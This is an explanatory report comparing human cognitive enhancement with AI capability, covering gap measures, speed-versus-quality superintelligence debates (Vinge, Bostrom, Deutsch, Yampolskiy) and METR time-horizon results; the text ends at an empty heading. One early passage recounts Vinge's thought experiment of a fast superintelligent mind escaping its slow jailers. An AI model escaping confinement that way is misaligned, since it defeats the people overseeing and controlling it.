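# Human cognitive enhancement and the intelligence gap between people and advanced AI

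## What is being compared: kinds of enhancement and ways to measure the gap

Human cognitive enhancement is any intervention that improves a healthy person's thinking. Some methods are old and ordinary, such as schooling, sleep and good food in infancy. Others include drugs for memory or concentration, mental training, electrical brain stimulation, genetic selection and implants. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) added notepads, spreadsheets and institutions such as peer review, and thought the whole list worth pursuing. He also expected that biological brains might one day no longer be the main seat of intelligence on Earth. Machines have faster parts, and people can copy a machine along with everything it has learned. Machines may also have qualitatively better designs, which he suspected could matter more than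 speed or memory.

Definitions differ over where enhancement begins. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) count a technological intervention as enhancement only if it raises some aspect of a person's functioning beyond what people consider normal or gives the person a capability that unenhanced people lack. This excludes pure therapy. On the usual view, a calculator is also excluded, because it does the multiplication for the user without improving the user's own arithmetic. Erler and Müller use a wider term, intellectual augmentation, to cover both enhancements and tools that improve a person's decisions without altering the person. The distinction matters for any comparison with AI because the gap between a person and a machine can be very different depending on whether the person has tools.

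The comparison usually arises from a worry that people won't keep pace with AI. Erler and Müller report the version that Elon Musk made famous, in which progress in AI makes people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. Whether any drug or implant could help depends on which part of thinking it improves and on what "keeping pace" means.

### Intelligence, speed, memory and accuracy

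General intelligence, loosely defined, is the ability to understand and solve new problems of many kinds. A woman who has never repaired a dishwasher and has no manual relies on it when she works out, from the puddle and the noise, that hers won't drain because the filter is blocked. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1997) describes it as a "very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience, and distinguishes it from book learning and skill at taking tests.

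The stricter sense is statistical. People who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common, such as verbal and numerical reasoning. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a widely used intelligence test, describes this as one of the most replicated findings in psychology. Since Charles Spearman, psychologists have studied the pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities behind many correlated scores, and have extracted a single common factor they call g. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in intelligence test scores, so more than half of the variation may have nothing to do with g.

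Psychologists disagree about what g is. The most common view is that g is a real property of a person that causes good test scores. The rival view is that g is a consequence of the scores, a summary of how a person does across many tests. This matters for enhancement because if g is a cause, there may be something in the brain that, if improved, would raise performance everywhere. If g is a summary, the only way to raise it is to improve many separate abilities together.

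An IQ score shows how a person compares with other people. The average is 100, and one standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, is 15 points. About 3% of Americans score above 130.

Speed, memory and accuracy are narrower things to compare. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the categories of human ability testing to apply to both people and AI systems, and this report uses its definitions. Speed is the ability to perform simple cognitive tasks quickly, such as finding one's flight on a crowded departures board.

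Working memory is the ability to hold information in active attention and use it. Remembering a phone number long enough to write it down takes only short-term storage, but mentally adding a tip to a restaurant bill and dividing the total by five takes working memory. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives a capacity of about four chunks, where a chunk is whatever the person treats as one item, and says the information lasts about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing it.

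Long-term memory holds an indefinite amount of information for an indefinite time. It includes facts and events, such as the name of someone met last year, and skills, such as riding a bicycle. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing new information and retrieving it as separate abilities, because a person or machine may be good at one and poor at the other.

Accuracy is freedom from error, as when someone copies out a sixteen-digit account number without getting a digit wrong. It is hard to consider separately from speed, because people can usually make fewer errors by taking longer. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews evidence that quicker decisions tend to be less accurate, a pattern researchers have found in insects, rodents and primates. The standard explanation is that a decision-maker gathers evidence at some rate and acts once the evidence reaches a threshold. A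 driver who sees debris on a motorway can lower the threshold and swerve at once, with a greater risk of swerving the wrong way, or can wait for a better look.

Faster answers alone are weak evidence of cognitive enhancement. A person who answers faster after taking a stimulant may be gathering evidence more quickly, or may just be less careful. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy data* argues that, in general, neither speed nor accuracy alone measures ability. A real gain means making fewer errors at the same speed, or answering faster without making more errors.

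### Narrow and general enhancement

Narrow enhancement improves speed, memory or accuracy without raising general intelligence, while general enhancement raises general intelligence. A student might take a pill and then remember a page of Spanish vocabulary after reading it once. If the student is no better at unfamiliar geometry proofs, the enhancement is narrow. If the student also finds it easier to do those proofs, solve logic puzzles and make sense of a badly drafted contract, the enhancement looks general.

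The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the dominant model of human abilities and the one Hendrycks and colleagues rely on, complicates the distinction between narrow and general enhancement because it treats speed and memory as parts of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total, and speed is one of them. A pill that affected only speed could therefore raise a person's overall score, though by at most ten points in a hundred. The distinction holds only if general intelligence means what the abilities have in common rather than their sum. The theory allows for this. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning, working memory, processing speed and long-term storage as "related but distinguishable". One of them could in principle improve alone, but because they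 are related, it would take experiments to show whether it does.

Erler and Müller also distinguish broad from narrow effects, but they classify them differently. They count better memory as broad and give better clinical judgment as their example of a narrow effect. By the definitions above, better memory is a narrow effect unless general intelligence rises with it.

### Three measures and two comparisons

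The gap between what people and AI systems can do is commonly stated as a difference (the higher performance minus the lower), a ratio (the higher divided by the lower), or a list of the tasks that only one side can do at all.

Suppose a person produces 10 units of some kind of mental work in a day, such as correct answers to technical questions, and an AI system produces 40. The difference is 30 and the ratio is 4. An enhancement then makes the person 20% more productive, and later the AI system's output doubles.

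| | Person | AI system | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, no enhancement | 10 | 40 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Now, with enhancement | 12 | 40 | 28 | 3.3 |
| Later, no enhancement | 10 | 80 | 70 | 8.0 |
| Later, with enhancement | 12 | 80 | 68 | 6.7 |

Enhancement made the gap smaller than it would otherwise have been at the same moment. The ratio is 3.3 instead of 4, and later it is 6.7 instead of 8. But the gap still grew over time, from a ratio of 4 without enhancement to 6.7 with it, and from a difference of 30 to 68. The first comparison shows whether enhancement helped the person relative to the machine, and the second shows whether people are catching up. Much apparent disagreement about enhancement and AI comes from one side making the first comparison and the other side making the second.

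The difference and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. The ratio falls whenever the person's output grows by a larger percentage than the AI system's, but the difference falls only when the person gains more units, which is much harder for whoever starts behind. If the person improves by 20% and the AI system by 10%, their scores rise from 10 and 40 to 12 and 44. The ratio drops from 4 to about 3.7, while the difference rises from 30 to 32. If the AI system's output doubles, the person's output would also have to double to hold the ratio at 4, and would have to reach 50 units, five times its starting level, to hold the difference at 30.

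Ratios also need a scale with a true zero, such as answers per day or hours per task. IQ has no true zero because it only places people relative to one another, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100. Claims that an AI system is "ten times smarter" than a human are therefore meaningless without a stated quantity to compare.

The list of tasks that only one side can do may stay the same while the other two measures change. If an enhanced person answers 12 questions instead of 10, but all 12 are of a kind she could already answer, she still can't do anything that was beyond her before. Vinge illustrated this possibility with the image of a dog's mind running at very high speed. Each side can also do tasks that the other can't. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a model that OpenAI has since superseded, full marks for mathematics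 and zero for the long-term storage of new memories, which ordinary people manage without trying. A single total, 57% in this case, doesn't show such differences.

### Where the question came from

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge presented *Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Besides artificial intelligence, he argued for intelligence amplification, which meant improving people's own powers through computer networks, better interfaces and eventually direct links to the brain. He thought this was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because human beings already embody a solution to the hardest development problems. Building on a working mind ought to be easier than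 finding out what a mind is and then constructing one from nothing. He remarked that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He expected advances in AI to be useful for amplification, and advances in amplification to be useful for AI.

People on the Extropians mailing list, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, discussed whether enhanced humans would matter once machines were more intelligent than any human. Bailey (1998), in *(Ir)Relevance of Transhumanity in a Strong AI Future*, argued that they would matter very little. He observed that nobody spends much time on the prospects of enhanced raccoons, because an enhanced raccoon would still be less intelligent than a person, and he argued that enhanced people would likewise still be less intelligent than the machines.

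Several members replied within days. Sandberg (1998) disputed the premise that the most intelligent party must run the world, and wrote that what counts is who has the most influence on events. He also thought that people could stay relevant by becoming part of the new intelligences, and guessed that AI with human support would be easier to develop and more profitable than standalone AI. Clemmensen (1998) pointed out that humans would create the machines, whereas raccoons did not create humans. The novelist Stross (1998) asked whether Bailey meant AI that merely thinks faster than people or AI that thinks better.

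When the argument resumed that May, Clemmensen went further and objected to the comparison itself. Clemmensen expected the first superintelligence to be a collaboration between one person and a computer, in which case "enhanced humans" and "AI" would not be separate parties to compare. The objection has some force if the person and the computer are very closely merged, but much less if the person takes a pill or types questions into a program that other people also use.

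People today give much the same answers as they did in the 1990s. One is that enhancement narrows the gap. In *Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, Hughes (1998) argued that enhanced people could add weaker AI systems to their own networks over time, and that the first human-level machines would be few compared with humans. Enhanced people who were networked together might therefore keep pace, though he regarded the outcome as open. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, by the blogger tsvibt (2025), makes the related argument that human intelligence amplification would probably lower the existential risk from AI. That claim is not strictly about the gap, and a person could accept it while believing that machines will end up far ahead.

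Bailey gives another answer, that enhancement makes no lasting difference. People who hold this view can accept that enhancement works. They think that biological improvement has a ceiling, or comes slowly, and that AI will pass any level enhanced people reach. In the table, they accept the increase from 10 to 12 and expect the values in the AI system's column to keep rising.

The remaining answer is that enhancement widens the gap, because more capable people would build more capable AI, and sooner. Vinge's remark that amplification would find uses in AI already contains this idea, and *HIA and X-risk part 2*, in which tsvibt argues against his own earlier case, collects reasons why amplification might increase the danger. In the table, the AI system reaches 80 units whether or not the people who work on it are enhanced. If enhanced engineers instead push it higher while the person stays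 at 12, the difference exceeds the unenhanced gap of 70 units once the system passes 82, and the ratio exceeds the unenhanced ratio of 8 once it passes 96.

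## Thought experiments: is a faster mind a smarter mind?

Nobody has run a human mind at a thousand times its normal speed, so people can only reason about what would happen. The answer matters for narrow enhancement. If enough extra speed makes a mind more intelligent, a drug that only makes people think faster moves them slightly closer to the most capable minds possible. If it doesn't, people could keep getting faster and still fail to understand things that a better mind would find easy.

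### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge drew the distinction while arguing that people could not safely confine a superintelligent machine. He asked his audience to imagine being a prisoner in a house, with little information passing in or out, whose jailers think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. He had little doubt that the prisoner would escape, given some years of the prisoner's own time. Three of those years would last about 95 seconds for the jailers.

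Vinge called this kind of mind, human-equivalent but fast, "weak superhumanity". He expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which is easy to believe, since three weeks at that speed would contain more than 57,000 years of experience.

"Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind than a human one. Vinge couldn't say exactly what it would be like, so he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. At a million times normal speed, those years would take just under nine hours. He left the question open but plainly expected the answer to be no. A dog that thought about a garden gate for a thousand years might learn everything a dog can learn about gates and still not understand what a property boundary is.

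He also mentioned the reverse case, in which engineers might build a human-equivalent mind on weak hardware if they let it run very slowly. That mind would take a week to make a remark that a person makes in a second, but it would still understand things that the fast dog never would.

Vinge's dog comparison is convincing about dogs, but it applies to people only if some possible mind is to us as we are to dogs, and he gave no argument that one is. Perhaps dogs lack some ability that humans have, and a mind with that ability needs only more speed and memory. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, an answer he posted to the Extropians list, repeated the point about dogs but wrote only that "some people think" the same holds for human brains, and he warned that the distinction might not be clear-cut.

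### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, but much faster. His simplest example is an emulation, a copy of a human brain that runs as software on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage, including Bostrom's figures. At 10,000 times normal speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

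The figures are about right, since four hours at the lower speed amount to roughly four and a half years, and eight hours at the higher speed to roughly 900. Bostrom exaggerates a little when he says a dropped teacup would seem to the faster mind to fall for several hours. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times normal speed.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes and discussion of an online reading group on the book, explains that this form suits tasks that divide into parts and improves with more minds or better organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more capable in kind, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice can't. *Superintelligence 5* compares the forms to the ways a baker can improve,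 by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

Bostrom had several reasons for treating the quality of intelligence as separate from its speed. One was that the difference between humans and other animals doesn't look like a difference in speed. Another was that some generally capable people lack one particular ability. People with congenital amusia, for instance, can't recognise or hum a simple tune. Bostrom concluded that such abilities depend on specialised circuits in the brain and that general intelligence alone doesn't replace them.

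There could then be talents that all humans lack, as completely as people with amusia lack the ability to perceive melody. A participant in the reading group borrowed an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a part of the mind devoted to modelling computer code. Someone who had it would notice a bug in a program as easily as most people notice a chair in a doorway.

Amusia is good evidence that brains contain specialised parts, but weaker evidence that a missing part makes a task impossible. Someone who can't recognise a tune by ear could still learn musical notation, write down the intervals and look the tune up. This would be slow and joyless, but it would give the right answer.

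Bostrom also pointed out that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers achieve far more than other clever animals, which suggests that human success comes from better brains and not just from belonging to a huge society. *Superintelligence 5* raises a fair doubt about this. Even an isolated band has language and knowledge inherited from many earlier generations, so it belongs to a larger collective than its living members.

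Some writers answer this question by definition. Shanahan (2012) counts an artificial intelligence as significantly more sophisticated than a human only if nobody could produce it simply by making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. The definition is clear, but it can't show that such a mind is possible.

On Bostrom's account, the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly (their direct reach) but not in what they can eventually do (their indirect reach). A speed superintelligence could spend its extra time on the research needed to design a mind of higher quality, and a quality superintelligence could design faster hardware. This softens the contrast with Vinge, because enough speed could lead to higher quality even if the two are different. But the fast mind must already be able to do the research, and a dog's mind couldn't design a human brain even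 with a thousand years of dog life.

It is also unclear how many more discoveries extra thinking would produce. Bostrom imagined a planet with enough people for 700,000 Newtons or Einsteins to be alive at once, assuming one for every 10 billion people. A participant in the reading group, Phil Goetz, objected that Europe had produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people. By his own unpublished count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, arguing that scientists can't read or recognise most of what other scientists produce. Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said the first prize-winning experiments needed little more than a sample and a few wires, while later ones were extremely difficult.

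These explanations have different consequences for a fast mind. If the problem is organisation, a single mind that does a thousand years of work avoids most of it, because it already knows what it has found. If discoveries get harder to make, the fast mind faces the same difficulty as everyone else, and its thousandth year of work yields much less than its first. The participants recognised that their evidence fitted both explanations.

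### The universality objection

Bostrom had earlier worked out a serious reason to doubt that a mind's quality is separate from its speed. In a mailing-list message, *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether speeding up a human brain enough would make it superintelligent. The argument that it would goes as follows.

1. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if someone writes the other machine's rules on its tape.
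2. By Church's thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a mechanical process can.
3. What a brain does is mechanical in this sense, and so is what any finite superintelligence does. Bostrom assumed here that the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues otherwise, is wrong.
4. A person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper, time and patience can follow the rules by hand, and so can act as a universal Turing machine.
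5. That person could therefore carry out the superintelligence's own program and get the same results.
6. The only remaining differences are how long the work takes and how much paper it needs, which is to say speed and memory.

If this is right, all cognitive enhancement is narrow. A treatment that appears to raise general intelligence must be improving speed or memory, or teaching the person a better procedure.

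Bostrom guessed that a program for general intelligence might be short enough to memorise, perhaps needing only a description of a simple neural network and its learning rule. He then described how to produce genius dogs. An experimenter teaches twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, which covers the basic operations of a Turing machine. The experimenter then copies their brains into an enormous computer and runs them at great speed, with the instructions written on a virtual tape so that the dogs needn't remember them. Dogs get bored and make mistakes, but not all at the same moment, so the experimenter accepts whatever answer most of them give and corrects the others with a mild virtual shock. The poodles could then run the program for general intelligence, or simulate the brain of a human genius.

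The recipe is a joke, but it reveals a problem with the objection. If following rules is enough to make a person superintelligent, it is enough for the poodles too, and a poodle lacks only the speed, memory and program to match Leonardo da Vinci. Few people will accept that. It seems more natural to say that the intelligence belongs to the program on the tape, or to the whole arrangement, and that the dogs are parts of the machinery. The same would then be true of the person with the scrap paper.

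In a note to his 2014 book, Bostrom observes that humans can in principle solve every computable problem. *Superintelligence 5* asks whether a quality superintelligence would then be anything more than a radically faster one.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, makes a version of the objection that doesn't depend on poodles being highly intelligent. He claims that people can create explanations, not just follow rules, and that they can explain anything that anyone can explain. The forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces the central passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*.

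Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. He argues that Rees must mean one of two things. If our brains are merely too slow or have too little memory, we can use computers, as people have used pencil and paper for centuries. If the limit is deeper and no tool could overcome it, then we could never explain part of the world. Deutsch considers believing this equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

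In *David Deutsch*, an episode of his podcast, Patel asked Deutsch why machines would never be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch distinguished hardware from software and said that hardware is limited only by speed and memory, both of which people can increase. He allowed that some ability, such as mathematical insight or love, might depend on a special part of the brain. But he said that part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it. A person born without the ability could have such a device installed.

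This is a good answer to the evidence from amusia, but it has an odd result. If an implant gave someone a missing talent, it would look like an increase in quality to the recipient, but Deutsch would describe it as more computing hardware with the right program. On his view, a treatment can improve the hardware and learning can improve the software, but neither extends what a person could in principle understand.

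The reply to Rees has a gap, because a world can have an explanation that some of its creatures can't grasp. Dogs live in the same quantum world as physicists, and their inability to understand quantum theory doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch's answer must be that humans have crossed a threshold that dogs haven't. He does say this cautiously, on the tentative assumption that the abilities involved arrived together in one jump. He also told Patel that one could in principle rewire an ape's brain to run a fully human mind, which would make the difference between an ape and a person one of software.

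Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between people. He cited a survey that put more than a fifth of American adults at its lowest level of literacy, where they had trouble with tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said the obstacle had to be software for so large a group, and compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but not enough to study it. Patel then raised identical twins who grew up in separate families, whose IQ scores he said correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond to some trait that the twins share and that nobody has measured. That is possible, but he couldn't name the trait, and it would have to affect parents in much the same way in different families.

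A believer in universality could give up this part of Deutsch's position and say that people differ in how fast they think and how much they can hold in mind. Researchers can check that claim against correlations between speed and g.

### Thirty-two million years with a pencil

Deutsch told Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that an ordinary computer differs from a universal Turing machine only because it has finite memory and will eventually break down. People working with pencils run into such limits almost immediately, but Deutsch said that we don't run into them when we use computers for everyday purposes.

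Suppose a machine does 10^15 operations in one second, and a person does the same operations by hand at one a second, without sleeping. The person would need about 32 million years. Eight billion people would need about a day and a half, if the work could be divided perfectly among them. In eighty years, one person would complete as many operations as the machine does in 2.5 millionths of a second. Copying out 16 gigabytes by hand, a normal amount of working memory for a home computer, would take about 500 years at one character a second.

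A participant in the reading group said that humans are too inaccurate to act as Turing machines, and another replied that they could build in protection against errors. The second was right, at least in theory. Suppose each worker gets 5% of the steps wrong, and 41 workers decide every step by majority vote. If their errors are independent, they have about a 95% chance of completing all 10^15 steps without a wrong result. Real workers would do worse, because they would tire at the same hours and misread the same smudged symbols.

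Deutsch said from the start that speed and memory were exceptions, so none of this refutes him, but it shows how much those exceptions cover. A person can't do a task that would take 32 million years, even if it is computable in principle, so it belongs on the list of tasks that only the machine can do.

Following a procedure is also different from finding one, and the person in Bostrom's argument has been given the superintelligence's program. One participant in *Superintelligence 5* imagined giving an extremely fast universal computer to a monkey, which would know that it wanted bananas but not how to use the computer to get them. Another pointed out that working out what to do is a design problem, which involves choosing goals, thinking of alternatives and searching among them.

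Speed helps little if a mind looks for the program by trying every possibility. There are about 10^30 programs that are 100 binary digits long, and a searcher who tested 10^15 of them a second would need about 40 million years to try them all. The searcher would also have to recognise the right one. Each extra digit doubles the number of programs, so a searcher a million times faster could test all programs only about 20 digits longer in the same time.

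A better method can save much more time than a faster computer. In a standard example, a programmer replaces a method that takes about n² steps for a problem of size n with one that takes about n log n. The new method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million. Doubling the computer's speed makes either method only twice as fast, whatever the size of the problem. So even if quality of thought comes down to speed in principle, having better thoughts is different in practice from running the same ones faster.

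To raise the question of understanding, a commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* cited the philosopher John Searle's story of a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without knowing any Chinese. The commenter added a more ordinary example: a child in kindergarten could learn to move the symbols of an advanced calculation around correctly, but would have no idea why and couldn't recover a forgotten step.

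Another commenter fairly objected that this misreads Deutsch, who doesn't say that carrying out a computation is the same as understanding it. But if the two are different, Turing's proof that people can carry out any procedure doesn't prove Deutsch's claim that they can understand any explanation. That claim is a further conjecture, and it is hard to test, because if there were an idea that no human could think of, no human could produce it as a counterexample.

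### Tasks that no person could learn

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that humans are not general intelligences. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He argues that people fail this test because narrow AI programs already do things that no unaided person can, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or predicting someone's age, sex and smoking habits from a photo of the retina. He suggests that we think of ourselves as general because the tasks we know about are mostly the ones we can do.

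He borrows a stranger example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and inserted a device that permanently shuffled the fibres. All the information would still reach the brain, but in the wrong places. LeCun says the brain would never learn to see as well as it normally does, because it expects neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the picture.

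Yampolskiy also quotes François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, on the limits of human thought. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers and can't handle four or more dimensions. They are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point.

Yampolskiy proposes proving that a task is beyond human learning by estimating how fast people learn and showing that even a life of 120 years would be too short to learn it. This would establish only a limit on speed, so it would support Deutsch as much as Yampolskiy.

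Deutsch could best answer that most of these examples concern skills, while his claim concerns explanations. No one can work out a password from the sound of typing, but people wrote software that can, and they can explain that different keys make slightly different sounds. A schoolchild with paper can multiply ten-digit numbers by doing a hundred single-digit multiplications. A geometer can't picture a four-dimensional cube but can prove that it has 16 corners.

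An investigator could work out even how the nerve's fibres were shuffled. Neighbouring points in a picture tend to have similar brightness, so comparing the fibres in pairs would show which ones belong together. There are about 500 billion pairs, which would take 16,000 years to compare at one a second, but very little time on a computer. Knowing exactly how the fibres were shuffled still wouldn't let the patient see properly.

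This answer preserves Deutsch's claim by narrowing it. People may be able to explain everything a machine does and still be unable to do it themselves, and the gap between people and AI depends on ability as well as understanding.

It also assumes that every explanation can be broken into pieces small enough for a human mind. Working memory is small, and paper helps only if a person can deal with a few items at a time, so it would not help with an idea that required considering forty items together. A much larger working memory might also need a much faster brain. One member of the reading group suggested that the brain may compare the items it holds in every possible order. If so, going from five items to nine would multiply the work by about 3,000. Nobody in the discussion knew whether the brain works this way.

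### Twice as fast and a million times as fast

The views hardly differ on a twofold gain in speed. A person who thinks twice as fast could finish a six-month project in three months, if thinking is what takes the time. An emulation that runs at 10,000 times human speed would then be 5,000 times as fast as she is. Deutsch would say that she has narrowed one of the only two differences between them, speed and memory. Vinge would say that she can now finish sooner what she could already have finished. She can do new tasks only where time was the obstacle, such as interpreting for a fast speaker, and the pencil-and-paper job would still take her 16 million years.

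If Deutsch is right, a person who thought a million times faster and had enough memory could in principle understand anything that any machine understood, and each working day would give her the equivalent of about 900 years to learn it. He also expects people to be able to use whatever technology makes machines fast. Patel doubted that this would be easy, and so did Vinge, who thought that adding a fast connection to the pathways already in the brain would be vastly harder than making a simple link. If Patel and Vinge are right, machines could reach that speed long before people do.

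If the quality of a mind is separate from its speed, the same woman would far outthink everyone she knows but might still not understand a better-designed mind. She could overcome this through what Bostrom calls indirect reach, by spending the centuries designing better minds, including her own. She has a much better chance of doing this than Vinge's dog, because she starts with language, writing and mathematics.

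But she would also have to wait for events in the outside world. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* noted that doctors must follow patients for years to learn a drug's effects, and that some astronomical events happen only once a decade. A decade would last ten million years for her. If she tried to follow by hand a program running at 10^15 operations per second, each second of the machine's work would still take her 32 years of outside time.

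Yampolskiy expects less from attempts to keep up with AI by merging people with machines. In his view, a human-level mind adds nothing to a fully general one and would only slow it down. Some of the tasks he calls impossible would become possible for a person who thought a million times faster than normal, because a life of 120 years would contain 120 million years of thought. At that speed, LeCun's patient would have plenty of time to work out how the surgeon had shuffled the nerve, but would still have to see with the shuffled nerve.

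## Measurements of AI against people, and how much time an enhancement would buy

Researchers measure how large the gap is, and how fast it is changing, by giving people and AI systems the same tasks. The best-known results come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR uses human working time as its unit, which makes it easy to ask how much difference it would make if people worked faster.

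### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of the tasks it is expected to complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. An agent is a model that can act on a computer over many steps. One with a 50% horizon of an hour would complete about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. The agent itself may spend only a few minutes on such a task.

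According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks and runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

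METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for horizons at 50% success. Horizons at 80% success doubled every 204 days but were four to six times shorter. A model that succeeded on hour-long tasks 50% of the time could reach 80% success only on tasks of 10 to 15 minutes.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days when it released a revised set of tasks in January. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, uses the same release to estimate growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, takes a large share of computing budgets.

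That slowdown had not shown up by November 2026, when METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account of the update: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

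The trend is much slower when models must answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports tests of this kind on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Much of the recent progress therefore seems to depend on models writing down their reasoning, just as people can solve harder problems with pencil and paper.

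The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons changed far more. If METR's times were off by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

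Each doubling also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount, as degrees Celsius do.

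### Judgment and everyday work

METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work. Reinforcement learning suits programming and mathematics because a program can check answers immediately.

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

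In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, though two led its index of AI capabilities.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of the company's researchers' tasks that agents completed without help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task that agents could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

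Agents can handle only much shorter tasks at higher success rates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents complete 80% of real tasks only when those tasks take about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer. Some of the difference arises because the people METR timed were generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the field might be as much as ten times faster. Naam argues that this doesn't explain the whole gap, and that horizons on real work are also growing much more slowly than forecasters predicted. He is persuasive about how short the horizons are, but OpenAI's figures for longer tasks show rapid growth at lower success rates.

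### Expert baselines and unfamiliar puzzles

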